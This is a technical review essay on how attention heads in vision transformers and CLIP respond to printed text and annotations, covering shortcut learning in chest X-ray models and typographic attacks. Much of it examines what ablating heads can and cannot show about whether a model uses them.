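Muhumuza and Kalenzi began with a base-sized vision transformer trained on ImageNet but never on X-rays. They gave it 200 chest X-rays from the online collection that DeGrave and colleagues used. For each of the 144 heads, they recorded how the CLS token divided its attention among the 196 patches.

On an X-ray with the text "D CLINO" in the top left corner, head 10 of layer 8 placed 34.6 per cent of its attention on a single patch there, about 68 times what each patch would get if attention were spread evenly. The highest figure for any other head was 12.4 per cent.

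They then compared the head's average attention per patch in the top left corner (three by three patches) with that in the centre (six by six patches), which they used to represent the lungs. They called an image "spurious" if the corner received more than twice as much attention per patch as the centre, as it did in 123 of the 200 images. The ratio averaged 57.5 in those images and 0.77 in the others.

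These ratios make the behaviour look more extreme than it is. The two groups cannot overlap because the ratio defines them. The ratio can also become very large when the lungs receive almost no attention. Each corner patch received an average of 0.0164 of the head's attention in the 123 images and 0.0028 in the others, a sixfold difference. Together, the nine corner patches received about 15 per cent of the head's attention in the first group and 2.5 per cent in the second, compared with 4.6 per cent if attention were spread evenly. Muhumuza and Kalenzi later write as if the head placed 34.6 per cent of its attention on annotations in all 123 images, but that figure comes from one image.

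Muhumuza and Kalenzi also tested whether the contents of the corner mattered. When they covered the text there with a flat grey square, the head attended to the corner more. They attribute this to the contrast between the square and its surroundings, so they then used inpainting, which fills an area with texture that matches the surrounding image. Attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose to 1.52 times its previous level in the 123 images where the head had favoured the corner, and was 0.99 times that level in the rest.

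Inpainting changes the corner's content but not its position, so the head is not purely positional. This is better evidence than an attention map alone, but it does not show that the head recognises text. The head's preference for a blank grey square suggests that it responds to contrast, and Muhumuza and Kalenzi call it a "corner-contrast detector".

The increase in attention to the lungs also does not show that the head began to detect disease. Attention weights sum to 1, so a head that attends less to one place must attend more to others. If the corner held 15 per cent of the attention and lost all of it, every other patch would receive about 1.18 times as much (1/0.85). The measured increase was larger, perhaps because some images started with much more attention on the corner or because inpainting also changed the scores of other patches.

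The same head favoured the corner in 158 of 200 NIH images (79 per cent). This is a fair replication, because Muhumuza and Kalenzi had chosen the head before testing it on those images. They also searched two other vision transformers for such a head, using the original 200 X-rays. The one they found in DeiT-Base favoured the corner in 88 per cent of images, and the one in ViT-Large did so in 80 per cent.

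These results make it less likely that the heads simply detect annotations. Muhumuza and Kalenzi attribute the first head's 62 per cent to the share of X-rays with annotations, but the DeiT-Base head favoured the corner in about 53 more of the same images. Either the first head misses many annotations, or the DeiT-Base head often attends to corners that have none. Manually recording which corners contain text would show which explanation is right.

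### The case for a hidden shortcut

Muhumuza and Kalenzi next fine-tuned the model on X-rays. In one version they trained only the last two layers and the classifier, and in another they trained all 12 layers.

| Model | Images in which the head favoured the corner | Average ratio of corner to lung attention |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 61.5% | 35.6 |
| Last two layers fine-tuned | 61.0% | 34.8 |
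| All layers fine-tuned | 62.5% | 29.2 |

They then removed the head from two X-ray classifiers that other people had fine-tuned. One was *vit-chest-xray*, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which distinguishes five diagnostic categories. Setting the head's output to zero changed the diagnosis in 4.9 per cent of the images in which the original head had favoured the corner and 5.2 per cent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.340, where the usual threshold is 0.05). In the other classifier, which detects pneumonia, only one of the 200 diagnoses changed.

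Removing three heads from the first classifier changed the diagnosis in 9.8 per cent of the images where the head had favoured the corner and in 11.7 per cent of the others. This difference was also not significant (p = 0.532).

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that many parts of the model carry information about annotations, so the model can still use that information after a few heads are removed. They argue that fine-tuning preserves the head because annotations indicate which hospital an X-ray came from, and the hospital helps to predict disease. If they are right, ordinary testing would not detect the shortcut until a hospital with different annotations started using the model.

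This explanation is plausible because earlier studies showed that convolutional networks used hospital markers. But Muhumuza and Kalenzi's experiments do not show that any of the transformers used them.

### Redundant or simply unused

The head already attended more to the corner before the model was trained on X-rays, so learning a shortcut from X-rays cannot have caused this. Fine-tuning could have given the head a new use, but only if the annotations predicted disease in the training X-rays. Muhumuza and Kalenzi assume that they did but don't report measuring this.

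More importantly, they measured how inpainting changed the head's attention but not how it changed the diagnosis. They had 200 X-rays with and without the contents of the corner, and could have run both versions through their two working classifiers. This would have tested for a shortcut much more directly than removing heads.

The ablation results cannot replace that test, because they could mean either that the model has other ways to read the annotations or that it does not use them at all. Changing the images would help to tell these apart.

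| Experiment | If the model uses the text redundantly | If the model does not use the text |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one head that reads the text | Little change | Little change |
| Remove the text from the image | Some diagnoses change | Little change |
| Swap text between patients with and without the disease | Diagnoses shift towards those of the text's original owners | Little change |
| Test on images whose text is unrelated to disease | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays about the same |

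Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that removing three heads rules out a weak or unimportant signal. But they chose the other two heads for concentrating their attention on few patches, not for attending to annotations. Neither placed more than about 9 per cent of its attention on any one patch. Removing these heads changed more diagnoses, so they have some effect, but this is little evidence of whether the model reads annotations by several routes.

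The sample was also too small to rule out a meaningful effect. Removing the first head changed the diagnosis in six of the 123 images where it had favoured the corner and in four of the other 77. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 7 percentage points fewer changes in the first group to 6 points more, so the true rate in the first group could be more than twice that in the second.

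It is also unclear whether Muhumuza and Kalenzi removed the right head. Hugging Face's *vit-xray-pneumonia-classification* lists a different, though closely related, pretrained model as the starting point for the pneumonia classifier. The head in the same position may well behave similarly, but they do not report checking its attention in either classifier. That check would also be a better test of fine-tuning, because both classifiers had already learned to diagnose X-rays.

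Even if a classifier encodes the annotations, it may not use them. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, showed the same for patient age in models that detect fluid around the lungs. They varied how much information the models encoded about age, using one training set in which patients with the condition were about 11 years older than the others and one in which the ages were balanced. Among models that encoded similar amounts of information about age, enough to predict it to within roughly nine years, performance differed by an average of 47 per cent per decade of age with the unbalanced training set and 1.6 per cent with the balanced one.

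The fine-tuning results are also less informative than they appear, because training the last two layers could not have changed the head's attention. A head in layer 8 depends only on the image and the weights up to that layer, so the reported change of one image must have another cause, such as a difference in how the images were processed.

Training all the layers could have changed the head, but Muhumuza and Kalenzi used only 200 images and went through them 15 times. The model therefore processed 3,000 images, counting repeats, compared with 1.2 million during the training of the chirp model. After fine-tuning, the head favoured the corner in two more images than before, which is weak evidence that fine-tuning reinforced the behaviour. But the average ratio of corner to lung attention fell by a statistically significant 18 per cent. Muhumuza and Kalenzi acknowledge that 200 images is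 few and propose comparing models trained on X-rays with and without annotations.

The study shows that a model trained on ordinary images can contain a head whose attention depends on what is in the corner of an X-ray. The head behaves this way in two X-ray datasets and still does so after a small amount of fine-tuning. This makes it more plausible that Bahador's text head came from pretraining, although that head is in the first layer and may work quite differently.

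### Removing patches to find what the output depends on

A more direct way to test a vision transformer for a shortcut is to remove parts of the image. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) remove one patch at a time and measure how much the model's confidence in the correct answer falls. They leave the patch out of the input sequence instead of painting over it, so no grey square affects the model's confidence.

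If ŷ is the model's confidence on the full image and ŷ₋ₖ is its confidence without patch k, the influence of that patch is

Δₖ = ŷ − ŷ₋ₖ

Kang and colleagues compare the influence of patches inside and outside a box drawn around the main object. One of their scores divides the largest influence outside the box by the largest influence inside it, so a score above 1 means that the most influential patch lies outside. Suppose a model classifies a photograph as a dog with 90 per cent confidence. If removing a patch of watermark reduces this to 80 per cent, and removing the most influential patch of the dog reduces it to 85 per cent, the score is 0.10/0.05, or 2. A second score compares the average influence of the patches inside and outside the box.

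Kang and colleagues applied the method to nearly 39,000 ImageNet photographs and three vision transformers of the same size. In some photographs, watermark patches had more influence than any part of the object. Training on ImageNet may therefore lead a model to detect printed marks, which could help explain the head that Muhumuza and Kalenzi found. This is only a possibility, because Kang and colleagues did not examine individual heads.

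High scores do not always indicate a shortcut. For the model trained on labelled images, the categories with the highest average scores among correctly classified photographs were "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball". These objects can be tiny, so the model may have to rely on their surroundings. It is reasonable to use the rest of a keyboard to recognise a space bar, even though that part of the image lies outside the box.

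Kang and colleagues also had no set of known shortcuts to check their scores against. They compared the method with one that adds noise inside or outside the object. The two methods agreed on whether an image showed a shortcut in only about 60 per cent of cases for the model trained on labels, and in nearly 80 per cent for DINO, which learns without labels.

The method can also miss shortcuts. If a hospital code covers two patches and the model can recognise it from either, removing one will have little effect. For X-rays, it would be better to remove all the patches containing the annotation at once, then compare the result with removing the same number of patches from another corner. Someone would still have to mark the annotations. With the chirp images, the program that draws each figure could record where the labels are.

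Kang and colleagues also tried using attention maps as a quicker substitute for removing patches. The resulting scores correlated with the originals at only 0.17 to 0.31 for the model trained on labels, compared with 0.59 to 0.83 for DINO. Muhumuza and Kalenzi found their annotation-reading head in a model trained on labels, so they have particular reason to check whether the patches it attends to affect the diagnosis.

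### How an unused head could become part of a shortcut

Training largely leaves an unused head alone, but fine-tuning the model on data in which the text predicts the label can change this. The head already provides information about the text, so later layers only have to learn to use it.

For example, suppose a model predicts the severity of a disease as

usc + wht

Here c is a sign of disease in the lungs and t is a text feature. The pretrained model represents them with strengths s and h, and fine-tuning learns the weights u and w, which start at zero. Let c, t and the true severity all have mean zero and variance one. If c and t have correlations r_c and r_t with the severity, gradient descent initially increases the lung feature's contribution in proportion to s²r_c and the text feature's in proportion to h²r_t.

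Suppose the lung feature predicts the disease better than the text does, with a correlation of 0.8 compared with 0.4, but the pretrained model represents the lung feature only a fifth as strongly. With s = 0.2 and h = 1, the lung feature's contribution grows at a rate of 0.032 and the text's at 0.4, which is more than 12 times as fast.

This simple model would eventually find the best weights with enough training, but deep networks do not always do so. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning (2023)* reports experiments that varied how well a feature predicted the label and how easily a network could extract it. Deep nonlinear networks relied on easily extracted features more than the statistically best classifier would, sometimes giving them more weight than features that predicted the label better. A pretrained head that already attends to annotations could make them easier to extract.

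A model can also inherit a shortcut from pretraining even when the correlation behind it is absent from the new training data. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs and trained a convolutional network on the altered dataset. They then adapted the network to other tasks using images without the square. Adding the square to test images still caused more errors than it did in models whose pretraining images had never contained it. Fine-tuning the whole network instead of training only the last layer reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

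Salman and colleagues explain this with a linear classifier. Each training example x changes the weights in the direction of x. If the training images contain nothing in the direction of the yellow square, training cannot change the classifier's response to it. A model fine-tuned on X-rays without annotations could keep whatever response to text it had learned from ImageNet.

This is a problem for one remedy Muhumuza and Kalenzi propose, removing annotations from the training images. That would stop the model from learning a new link between text and disease, but it might not remove an inherited one. When Salman and colleagues instead added the yellow square evenly across all categories of the new task, fine-tuning the whole network removed the square's effect, but training only the last layer did not fully remove it. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky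 (2023) likewise found that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct inherited biases, often with little loss of performance.

For chest X-rays, it may therefore be better to keep the annotations but make them unrelated to the disease, for instance by adding the same range of hospital codes to images of patients with and without the disease. The model would then make mistakes whenever it relied on a code, and training could correct them.

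## Text-reading heads in CLIP that matter only when text is present

Muhumuza and Kalenzi found that removing a head that attended to X-ray annotations changed few diagnoses, but they did not test images whose annotations would mislead the model. Researchers have run such a test on CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. Removing a small group of CLIP's attention heads hardly affects how well it recognises objects in ordinary photographs, but raises its accuracy by about 20 percentage points when the photographs carry a misleading printed word.

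### Why captions teach a model to read

CLIP consists of an image model, often a vision transformer, and a text model, each of which turns its input into a vector. Training on large batches of captioned images from the web adjusts both models so that each image's vector points in a similar direction to its own caption's vector and away from those of the other captions in the batch. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest phrase.

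Printed words can make this matching much easier. If a book cover shows a title and the caption repeats it, the printed title identifies the right caption better than anything else in the picture. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) reports that text-recognition software found text in 54.6 per cent of the images in LAION-2B, the two-billion-image dataset used to train many of the OpenCLIP models. About 15 per cent of all caption words also appeared in the image, or 30 per cent if near matches count.

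The makers of LAION-2B used an earlier CLIP model to discard image-caption pairs that matched poorly, which probably favoured images containing text. But 37 per cent of images in CC12M, a dataset built without CLIP, also contained text.

Lin and colleagues then trained small CLIP models on different parts of LAION-2B. Models trained only on images with text were best at matching a picture of a word to that word but poor at recognising objects. After training on 12 million image-caption pairs, a vision transformer classified 12.9 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly if all its training images had contained text, and 37.0 per cent if none had. Reading is therefore useful for CLIP's pretraining task but not for most object recognition.

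Reading text can also make CLIP less accurate. *Not What You Asked For*, a 2026 study of household robots, describes how Goh and colleagues stuck handwritten labels on objects and CLIP classified each object as the thing named on its label. The study also cites a test of 99 models in which such typographic attacks lowered accuracy by an average of 26 per cent.

### From attention scores to a group of heads

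Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for text-reading heads in five OpenCLIP models of different sizes. They took photographs from 100 ImageNet categories and printed the name of a wrong category at a random place on each. They then trained two linear classifiers on the CLS token's vector after each layer, one to predict the object and the other the printed word.

Accuracy on the object rose gradually through the network, while accuracy on the word stayed low in the early layers, rose steeply in the second half and ended above 99 per cent in all five models. Attention layers generally raised both accuracies, and feed-forward layers tended to lower them. This suggests that attention heads move the word's identity to the CLS token late in the network, although the patches could hold it earlier.

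To find these heads, Hufe and colleagues measured how much of the CLS token's attention to the picture falls on text. Apart from a constant factor, a head's score is the average over images of

T = Σ_text A_t / Σ_all A_t

where A_t is the CLS token's attention to patch t. The upper sum covers the patches with text and the lower sum covers all patches. They used 10,000 photographs with text added at the bottom centre. In the smallest model, ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all of them in the second half of the network. The steep rise in word accuracy began only after these heads.

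Because the text was always at the bottom, a head that attends to the bottom edge regardless of its contents would also score well. The next step partly controls for this by measuring how each head affects accuracy when the words are placed at random. Hufe and colleagues removed heads one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. They kept a removal only if it improved accuracy on the images with misleading words, and stopped before accuracy on the normal images had fallen by a full percentage point. They also stopped if ten removals in a row failed to help. To remove a head, they set its output to the CLS token to zero and left its output to the patches unchanged.

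| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy on normal images, before and after | Accuracy with misleading words, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 74.4%, 75.0% | 46.9%, 66.8% |
| ViT-L | 29 | 79.8%, 79.5% | 51.9%, 72.2% |
| ViT-H | 24 | 83.7%, 83.4% | 54.1%, 75.3% |
| ViT-G | 29 | 83.2%, 82.6% | 46.7%, 68.8% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 85.1%, 84.7% | 61.9%, 78.6% |

The largest gain was 22.06 percentage points, in ViT-G, and the loss on normal images was always below one point. The largest loss on two other sets of normal images was 1.74 points. Hufe and colleagues report that they removed at most 10.1 per cent of a model's heads, in ViT-L. They counted 12 heads per layer in every model, but ViT-L has 16, so the share is probably closer to 7.6 per cent.

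Text also affects the answer through parts of the model other than the removed heads. In ViT-G, misleading words lowered accuracy by 36.5 points. Removing the heads recovered about 60 per cent of that loss, while blurring the words recovered about 90 per cent, even though the blur still covered part of the picture. Most of the errors left after removing the heads therefore came from text that still influenced the model, rather than from words hiding the object.

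### What the heads do when there is no text

Hufe and colleagues examined head 5 of layer 6 in ViT-B, which had that model's highest score. In this head, the CLS token attended more to the patches when words had been added to the photograph. Otherwise it attended more to itself, which they interpret as an attention sink. The normal photographs formed two groups, and in the group with more attention to the patches they found incidental text such as watermarks and copyright notices, so the head was also responding to text they had not added. The total attention to the patches separated images with added words from normal ones with an AUC of 0.887, and some of the errors were presumably photographs that already contained text.

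They then changed this attention directly in all the selected heads. If A* is the CLS token's attention to the patches, the altered attention is

A(α) = [α, (1 − α) A* / ‖A*‖]

where the first entry is the CLS token's attention to itself and ‖A*‖ is the total attention to the patches. Raising α made the model less likely to choose the printed word and more likely to choose the object, and lowering α did the opposite. One figure caption in the paper reverses the direction, but the equation and the written results agree.

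If a head gives 60 per cent of its attention to the CLS token, 30 per cent to text and 10 per cent to the rest of the picture, raising the CLS token's share, α, to 0.9 leaves 7.5 per cent for the text and 2.5 per cent for the rest. The head then passes on a quarter as much from the text patches, but a rescaled attention map looks the same and the score T remains 0.75, because both leave out the CLS token's attention to itself. Such a map or score can be used to identify a head that favours text, but not to tell whether the head is active on a given image.

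### Locating the heads without labels

The search by Hufe and colleagues needs labelled images, because it measures accuracy after each removal. In July 2026, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, proposed a score that needs only unlabelled images with text added in a known place. It takes account of what a head passes on as well as where it attends. For a direction u in the head's output, let V_j be the strength of patch j's value vector along u, and let F = Σ_j A_j V_j be the head's total. Increasing patch j's attention score s_j changes this total at the rate

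∂F/∂s_j = A_j (V_j − F)

If a head gives 80 per cent of its attention to text with a value of 0.1 and 20 per cent to an object with a value of 2, F is 0.48. The rate is −0.304 for the text and +0.304 for the object. Along this direction the head mostly passes on information about the object, although it looks like a text head if judged by attention alone.

To compute the score, Liu and colleagues kept only the positive rates, averaged them separately over patches with and without text, and divided the text average by the sum of the two averages. They repeated this for many random directions and selected heads that scored well above the average for their layer. Averaged over random directions, the score roughly reflects a patch's attention weight and how much its value vector differs from the head's overall output, but it does not test whether the vector encodes letters.

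Four months later, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, replaced the random directions with features learned separately for each head. For a second score, they collected the images that most strongly activate each feature and used CLIP to measure how similar those images are to one another. A text feature responds to product labels, watermarks and street signs that otherwise have little in common, unlike a feature for Siamese cats, which responds to similar pictures. Low similarity therefore suggests a text head, and computing it requires no added text.

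The November paper objects that the attention score may rank heads by correlation instead of cause, because a head can attend to text without passing on information about it. The objection is right in principle, and Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements of BERT show why it matters. But Hufe and colleagues used attention only to order the heads for testing, and their accuracy checks could reject a head that attended to text without affecting the answer.

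The published comparisons do not show exactly how much worse the attention score is. In July, Liu and colleagues gave both methods the same small dataset, and their method was 6.1 points more accurate on average across four sets of images with misleading text. For ViT-L, however, the attention-based method was ahead on two of the four sets. The methods also choose heads differently after scoring them, so the gap cannot be attributed to the scores alone.

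A more direct test compares each head's score with the effect of suppressing that head alone. In November, Liu and colleagues reported rank correlations of 0.71 for the image-similarity score and 0.57 for the text score in ViT-B, and 0.40 and 0.35 in ViT-H. They gave no correlation for the attention score. Even the newer scores predict the effect only moderately well, and less well in the larger model.

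These heads seem to respond to the appearance of writing, whether or not it is readable. In control tests, scrambled letter shapes produced almost the same ranking of heads as real words in ViT-B, with a correlation of 0.98, and a fairly similar one in ViT-H, at 0.79. In ViT-H, plain rectangles, textures and blank borders predicted each head's effect much less well than writing did. In ViT-B, however, solid and blank borders predicted it about as well as real words, with a correlation of about 0.55. Some "text" heads in this smaller model may therefore attend to the edge of the picture, where the text was added.

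### A null result on ordinary images

Whether these heads help, harm or barely affect CLIP's accuracy depends on the images and the task. A test on ordinary photographs alone would probably suggest that the heads are unimportant. In ViT-B, removing the eight heads slightly raised accuracy on such photographs. Removing them raised accuracy by 19.9 points on the photographs with misleading words, but when Hufe and colleagues had the model identify printed words from short lists, it lowered accuracy from 55.5 to 25.0 per cent.

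Very few heads may be enough to produce this pattern. In July, Liu and colleagues stopped the CLS token from receiving anything from the patches through four heads of ViT-H. Accuracy on one set of images with misleading text rose from 53.4 to 66.5 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary images barely changed, from 83.8 to 83.9 per cent.

Late heads in general matter more for ordinary images than the selected heads do. In November, Liu and colleagues suppressed 20 random sets of late heads in each model, each the same size as the set they had selected with the image-similarity score. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by an average of 3.9 to 11.6 points, depending on the model, compared with at most 3.3 points for the selected heads. On images with misleading text, suppressing the selected heads improved accuracy more than suppressing the best random set in all five models, though by only 0.2 points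 in ViT-bigG.

The 3.3-point loss, also in ViT-bigG, shrank to 0.4 points when Liu and colleagues suppressed a head only on images where its output to the CLS token was unusually large compared with its output on text-free images. Most of the protection against misleading words remained. This supports the attention experiment with evidence from the heads' outputs, since many of the heads appear to write more when text is present.

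An average over mixed images can hide such heads too. In ViT-G, removal costs 0.66 points on normal images and gains 22.06 points on images with misleading words. If a share p of the test images contains such words, the average change is

−0.66(1 − p) + 22.06p

which is zero when p is about 2.9 per cent. A test set with that mixture would show no effect, even though the heads were changing many answers in both directions.

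Specialised models can have the same weakness. Hufe and colleagues tested a ViT-L skin-lesion model, for which printed words should be irrelevant. On one set of melanoma images, adding misleading labels lowered accuracy from 84.1 to 62.1 per cent. Removing the text heads raised it to 81.4 per cent. Accuracy on unlabelled images barely changed, at 84.4 per cent, so testing only those images would not have revealed the problem.

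The lesson applies differently to Bahador's spectrograms. They all contain text, so the ablations tested the text head with its feature present, but the text may have been the same in every image. If every figure has the same axis labels, ablating a head that passes on their contents could have little effect until the numbers change. Ablating the head on figures with altered time axes would test this. A small effect there would be much better evidence that the head is irrelevant than a small effect on the original figures.

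The choice of inputs also affects what a head seems to detect. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (Feucht, Krojer and colleagues, 2026) describes heads in the language part of image question-answering models that output the word printed in a picture. Replacing the outputs of the top 10 per cent of heads with their averages completely removed the models' ability to transcribe words. But in Qwen3-VL-2B, two of these heads attended to a cartoon's subtitle when the model was prompted to transcribe the text, and to a mouse when it was prompted to name the animal in the picture. In the 8B version, forcing such heads to attend to a bird's wing made the model output "feathers". "Text head" therefore accurately describes what these heads do on the reading task, but is too narrow as a general description.

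*How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) also shows how the task affects which heads seem important. On questions about scanned documents, masking 20 text-reading heads lowered scores by nearly 20 per cent, while masking 20 heads that retrieve information from written passages lowered them by 9.2 per cent. On questions about ordinary written passages, masking the retrieval heads lowered scores more.

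### Early and late text detectors

The late rise in word accuracy in CLIP is a reason to doubt that Bahador's layer 1 head recognises text as such. Layer 1 keys come directly from single patches, so the head cannot select patches based on whether they belong to a word that spans several. It could respond to strokes within one patch, but fine hatching or closely spaced tick marks might produce the same response. Bahador and Lankarany's program slightly blurs the spectrogram itself, so the labels may be the sharpest fine detail in the figure. If so, a head that responds to any fine, high-contrast texture would look like a text detector.

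The comparison is only suggestive, because the models and measurements differ. CLIP learned from captions that often repeat printed words, while Bahador's pretrained model may have had no such reason to identify them. Hufe and colleagues measured attention from the CLS token, whereas Bahador averaged attention between patches, excluding the CLS token. Hufe and colleagues' classifiers also had to tell 100 words apart, which is much harder than detecting text. A model could detect text in layer 1 and identify the word only in layer 8. The 2026 papers also don't show that CLIP lacks early text heads, since both searched only the last fifth of the layers.

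Two experiments would make the comparison fairer. The first is to train a classifier after each layer of both models to predict whether a patch contains text, instead of which word the image contains. The second is to show Bahador's layer 1 head the controls from the November paper, replacing the axis labels with scrambled letters, a fine texture, a solid rectangle or a blank area. If the texture attracts as much attention as the labels, "fine-texture head" would be a better name. If real and scrambled letters attract much more attention than a texture of equal contrast and detail, the head responds to something more specific to writing, even in the first layer.

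## What removing a head can and cannot show

CLIP's text heads have little effect on its answers for ordinary photographs but change many answers when misleading words appear. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a model never uses a head. The effect may be small because nothing later in the model depends on what the head writes. Other heads may also already supply the same information, or start supplying it after the head is removed (self-repair). Or the test inputs may lack whatever the head responds to. Any of these could explain the tiny changes in loss in Bahador's study and the mostly unchanged diagnoses in Muhumuza and Kalenzi's.

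### Heads that duplicate each other

Suppose heads a and b detect the same feature. Each writes 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and the model's output is

min(1, a + b)

For an image with the feature, a = b = 1 and the output is 1. Without a, the output is min(1, 0 + 1), which is still 1, and the same is true without b. Without both, it falls to 0. Removing either head alone therefore has no effect, even though the two together account for the whole output.

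A third head, n, might also write 1 whenever the feature is present, although no later layer reads that value. The attention map of n could look just like those of a and b.

| Heads removed | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| a, b or n alone | 1 |
| a and n | 1 |
| b and n | 1 |
| a and b | 0 |
| a, b and n | 0 |

Of the pairwise tests, only removing a and b together shows that the model depends on either of them. Removing n makes no difference, whichever other heads are removed.

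A backup that matters only after another head fails can produce the same results as a duplicate. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe a model whose output is

q + (1 − q)b

where q is 1 while the main heads are working and 0 once researchers have removed them. While q is 1, neither removing b nor changing it slightly affects the output. Once q is 0, the output equals b. In the intact model, b and an unread head can have the same activity, gradient and ablation effect, so no score that uses only these measurements can tell them apart.

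### What researchers put in the head's place

Researchers can remove a head by replacing its output with zero (zero ablation), with its average output (mean ablation), or with its output on another input chosen at random (resample ablation). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes using the constant that harms the model's performance least.

These choices can give different results even in the simple example. Suppose half the images contain the feature, and the correct output is 1 for those images and 0 for the rest. The table shows the model's average squared error.

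| Replacement | Error after removing a | Error after removing a and b |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Resample | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Best constant | 0 | 0.25 |

Mean ablation makes head a write 0.5 on images without the feature, so the output is wrong by 0.5 on those images. Resampling makes it write 1 on half of them. Head b still carries all the information needed for the correct output, so these errors come entirely from the replacement, an effect that *Optimal ablation for interpretability* calls spoofing. When both heads are removed, the model has no information about whether the feature is present. The error is then at least 0.25, and the other three methods double that.

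The errors after removing a wrongly suggest that the model needs that head. But they are good evidence that the model reads it, since no replacement for n would change the output. To test whether a model reads a head, researchers should therefore remove it and also swap its outputs between images with and without the feature, in both directions. This test can mislead too. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work in which copying part of a network's activity succeeded through a normally dormant parallel pathway, although other researchers disputed how common this is.

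Zero ablation works well in the example only because both heads naturally write 0 on half the images. A real head may never write 0, and later layers may depend on the constant part of its output. This may have happened in an experiment by Li and colleagues, who removed heads by setting their attention weights to zero and found that one first-layer head was among the most important to the model's predictions. On a photograph of a macaw, they traced its effect to the CLS token's attention to itself. But in the first layer the CLS token is the same for every image, so this attention can carry information about the photograph only through changes in the attention weight. Mean ablation of this head might leave the predictions almost unchanged.

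Zero ablation can also change how the model scales everything else. Before a language model scores possible next words, it divides its final vector by a factor S that is proportional to the vector's length. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, show that removing a head in the last layer changes the correct word's score by

(S/S′ − 1) × score + (S/S′) × ΔD

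where S′ is the factor after the removal and ΔD is the change in the head's direct contribution to the score. Suppose the score is 10, the head contributed 0.1 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.2 − 0.102, or about +0.1. Removing a helpful head has made the right answer look more likely.

Rushing and Nanda examined the 2 per cent of words to which one head in the small language model Pythia-160M contributed most. S was larger than S′ for 90.7 per cent of these words with resampling, 98.8 per cent with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. Similar effects are possible in vision transformers, which also normalise their vectors.

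*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also reports that zero ablation was too aggressive. When researchers removed everything outside a chosen set of components, they had to keep more components to maintain performance with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

Of the three common methods, zero ablation is the most likely to create false effects by pushing a model outside its normal activity, but mean ablation and resampling can do so too. In the example, neither head ever writes the mean value of 0.5. Resampling uses values that occur, but it can combine a = 1 with b = 0, which never happens in the intact model. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention produce unnatural activity, which may or may not change the conclusions. If a head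 matters under zero ablation but not under mean ablation, the model probably needs something constant from it.

### Self-repair in language models

Early research on self-repair used unfinished sentences that name two people and then describe one of them giving something to the other. If a sentence mentions John and Mary and ends with "Mary gave some milk to", GPT-2 Small should complete it with "John". Three heads called name movers contribute much of this prediction by copying the right name to the output. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) removed all three and measured how the contributions of later heads changed.

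Two later heads accounted for 39 per cent of the compensation. These heads normally lower the score of a word that the model is about to copy from earlier in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, such a head makes the model less likely to repeat "love". With the name movers removed, these heads had less to suppress, so they lowered scores less. Other heads, known as backup name movers, began to raise the score of the right name.

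The suppression heads show why "repair" can be misleading. If an early head adds 1 to a word's score and a later head responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the early head also removes the subtraction. The score therefore falls by only 0.3, which accurately measures the early head's net contribution. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair comes from this kind of opposition, which already exists in the intact model.

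Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in ordinary text by removing one head at a time from several language models. They measured self-repair as the head's direct contribution to the correct word's score minus the fall in that score after removal. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the model overcompensated and did better without the head. Changes in scaling could account for self-repair equal to roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution, although Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as only a rough guide.

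Self-repair is incomplete, so ablating one head at a time can still find many important heads. But this evidence concerns heads that contribute directly to the output, and most of those are late in the network. Bahador's 13 heads are early and probably act through later layers, where different kinds of compensation may occur.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) provides some evidence from experiments that removed blocks of an image model in pairs and groups, and compared the results with those of disturbances of the same size in the same places. Other blocks compensated for the missing ones, and the compensation depended on what the missing blocks had computed, not just on the size of the disturbance. A block is much larger than a head, so the result shows that compensation occurs in vision models but not how common it is for single heads.

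The measured effect of removing a head also depends on the inputs. Rushing and Nanda found that heads tend to make large contributions to only a small share of words. If a head changes the score by 0.5 on 2 per cent of words and does nothing elsewhere, its average effect is only 0.01. They also note that the backup name movers sometimes copy names in ordinary text even when no one has removed another head, so these heads are backups only on the sentences that researchers first used to study them.

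### Removing heads in groups

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images, and identifies heads that push the model to answer from general knowledge rather than from the image. Removing a group of 21 such heads from Qwen-VL 7B changed some of the model's answers. In 85.5 per cent of those cases, removing any single head left the answer unchanged. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3 per cent, and one head produced 60.3 per cent of the group's effect.

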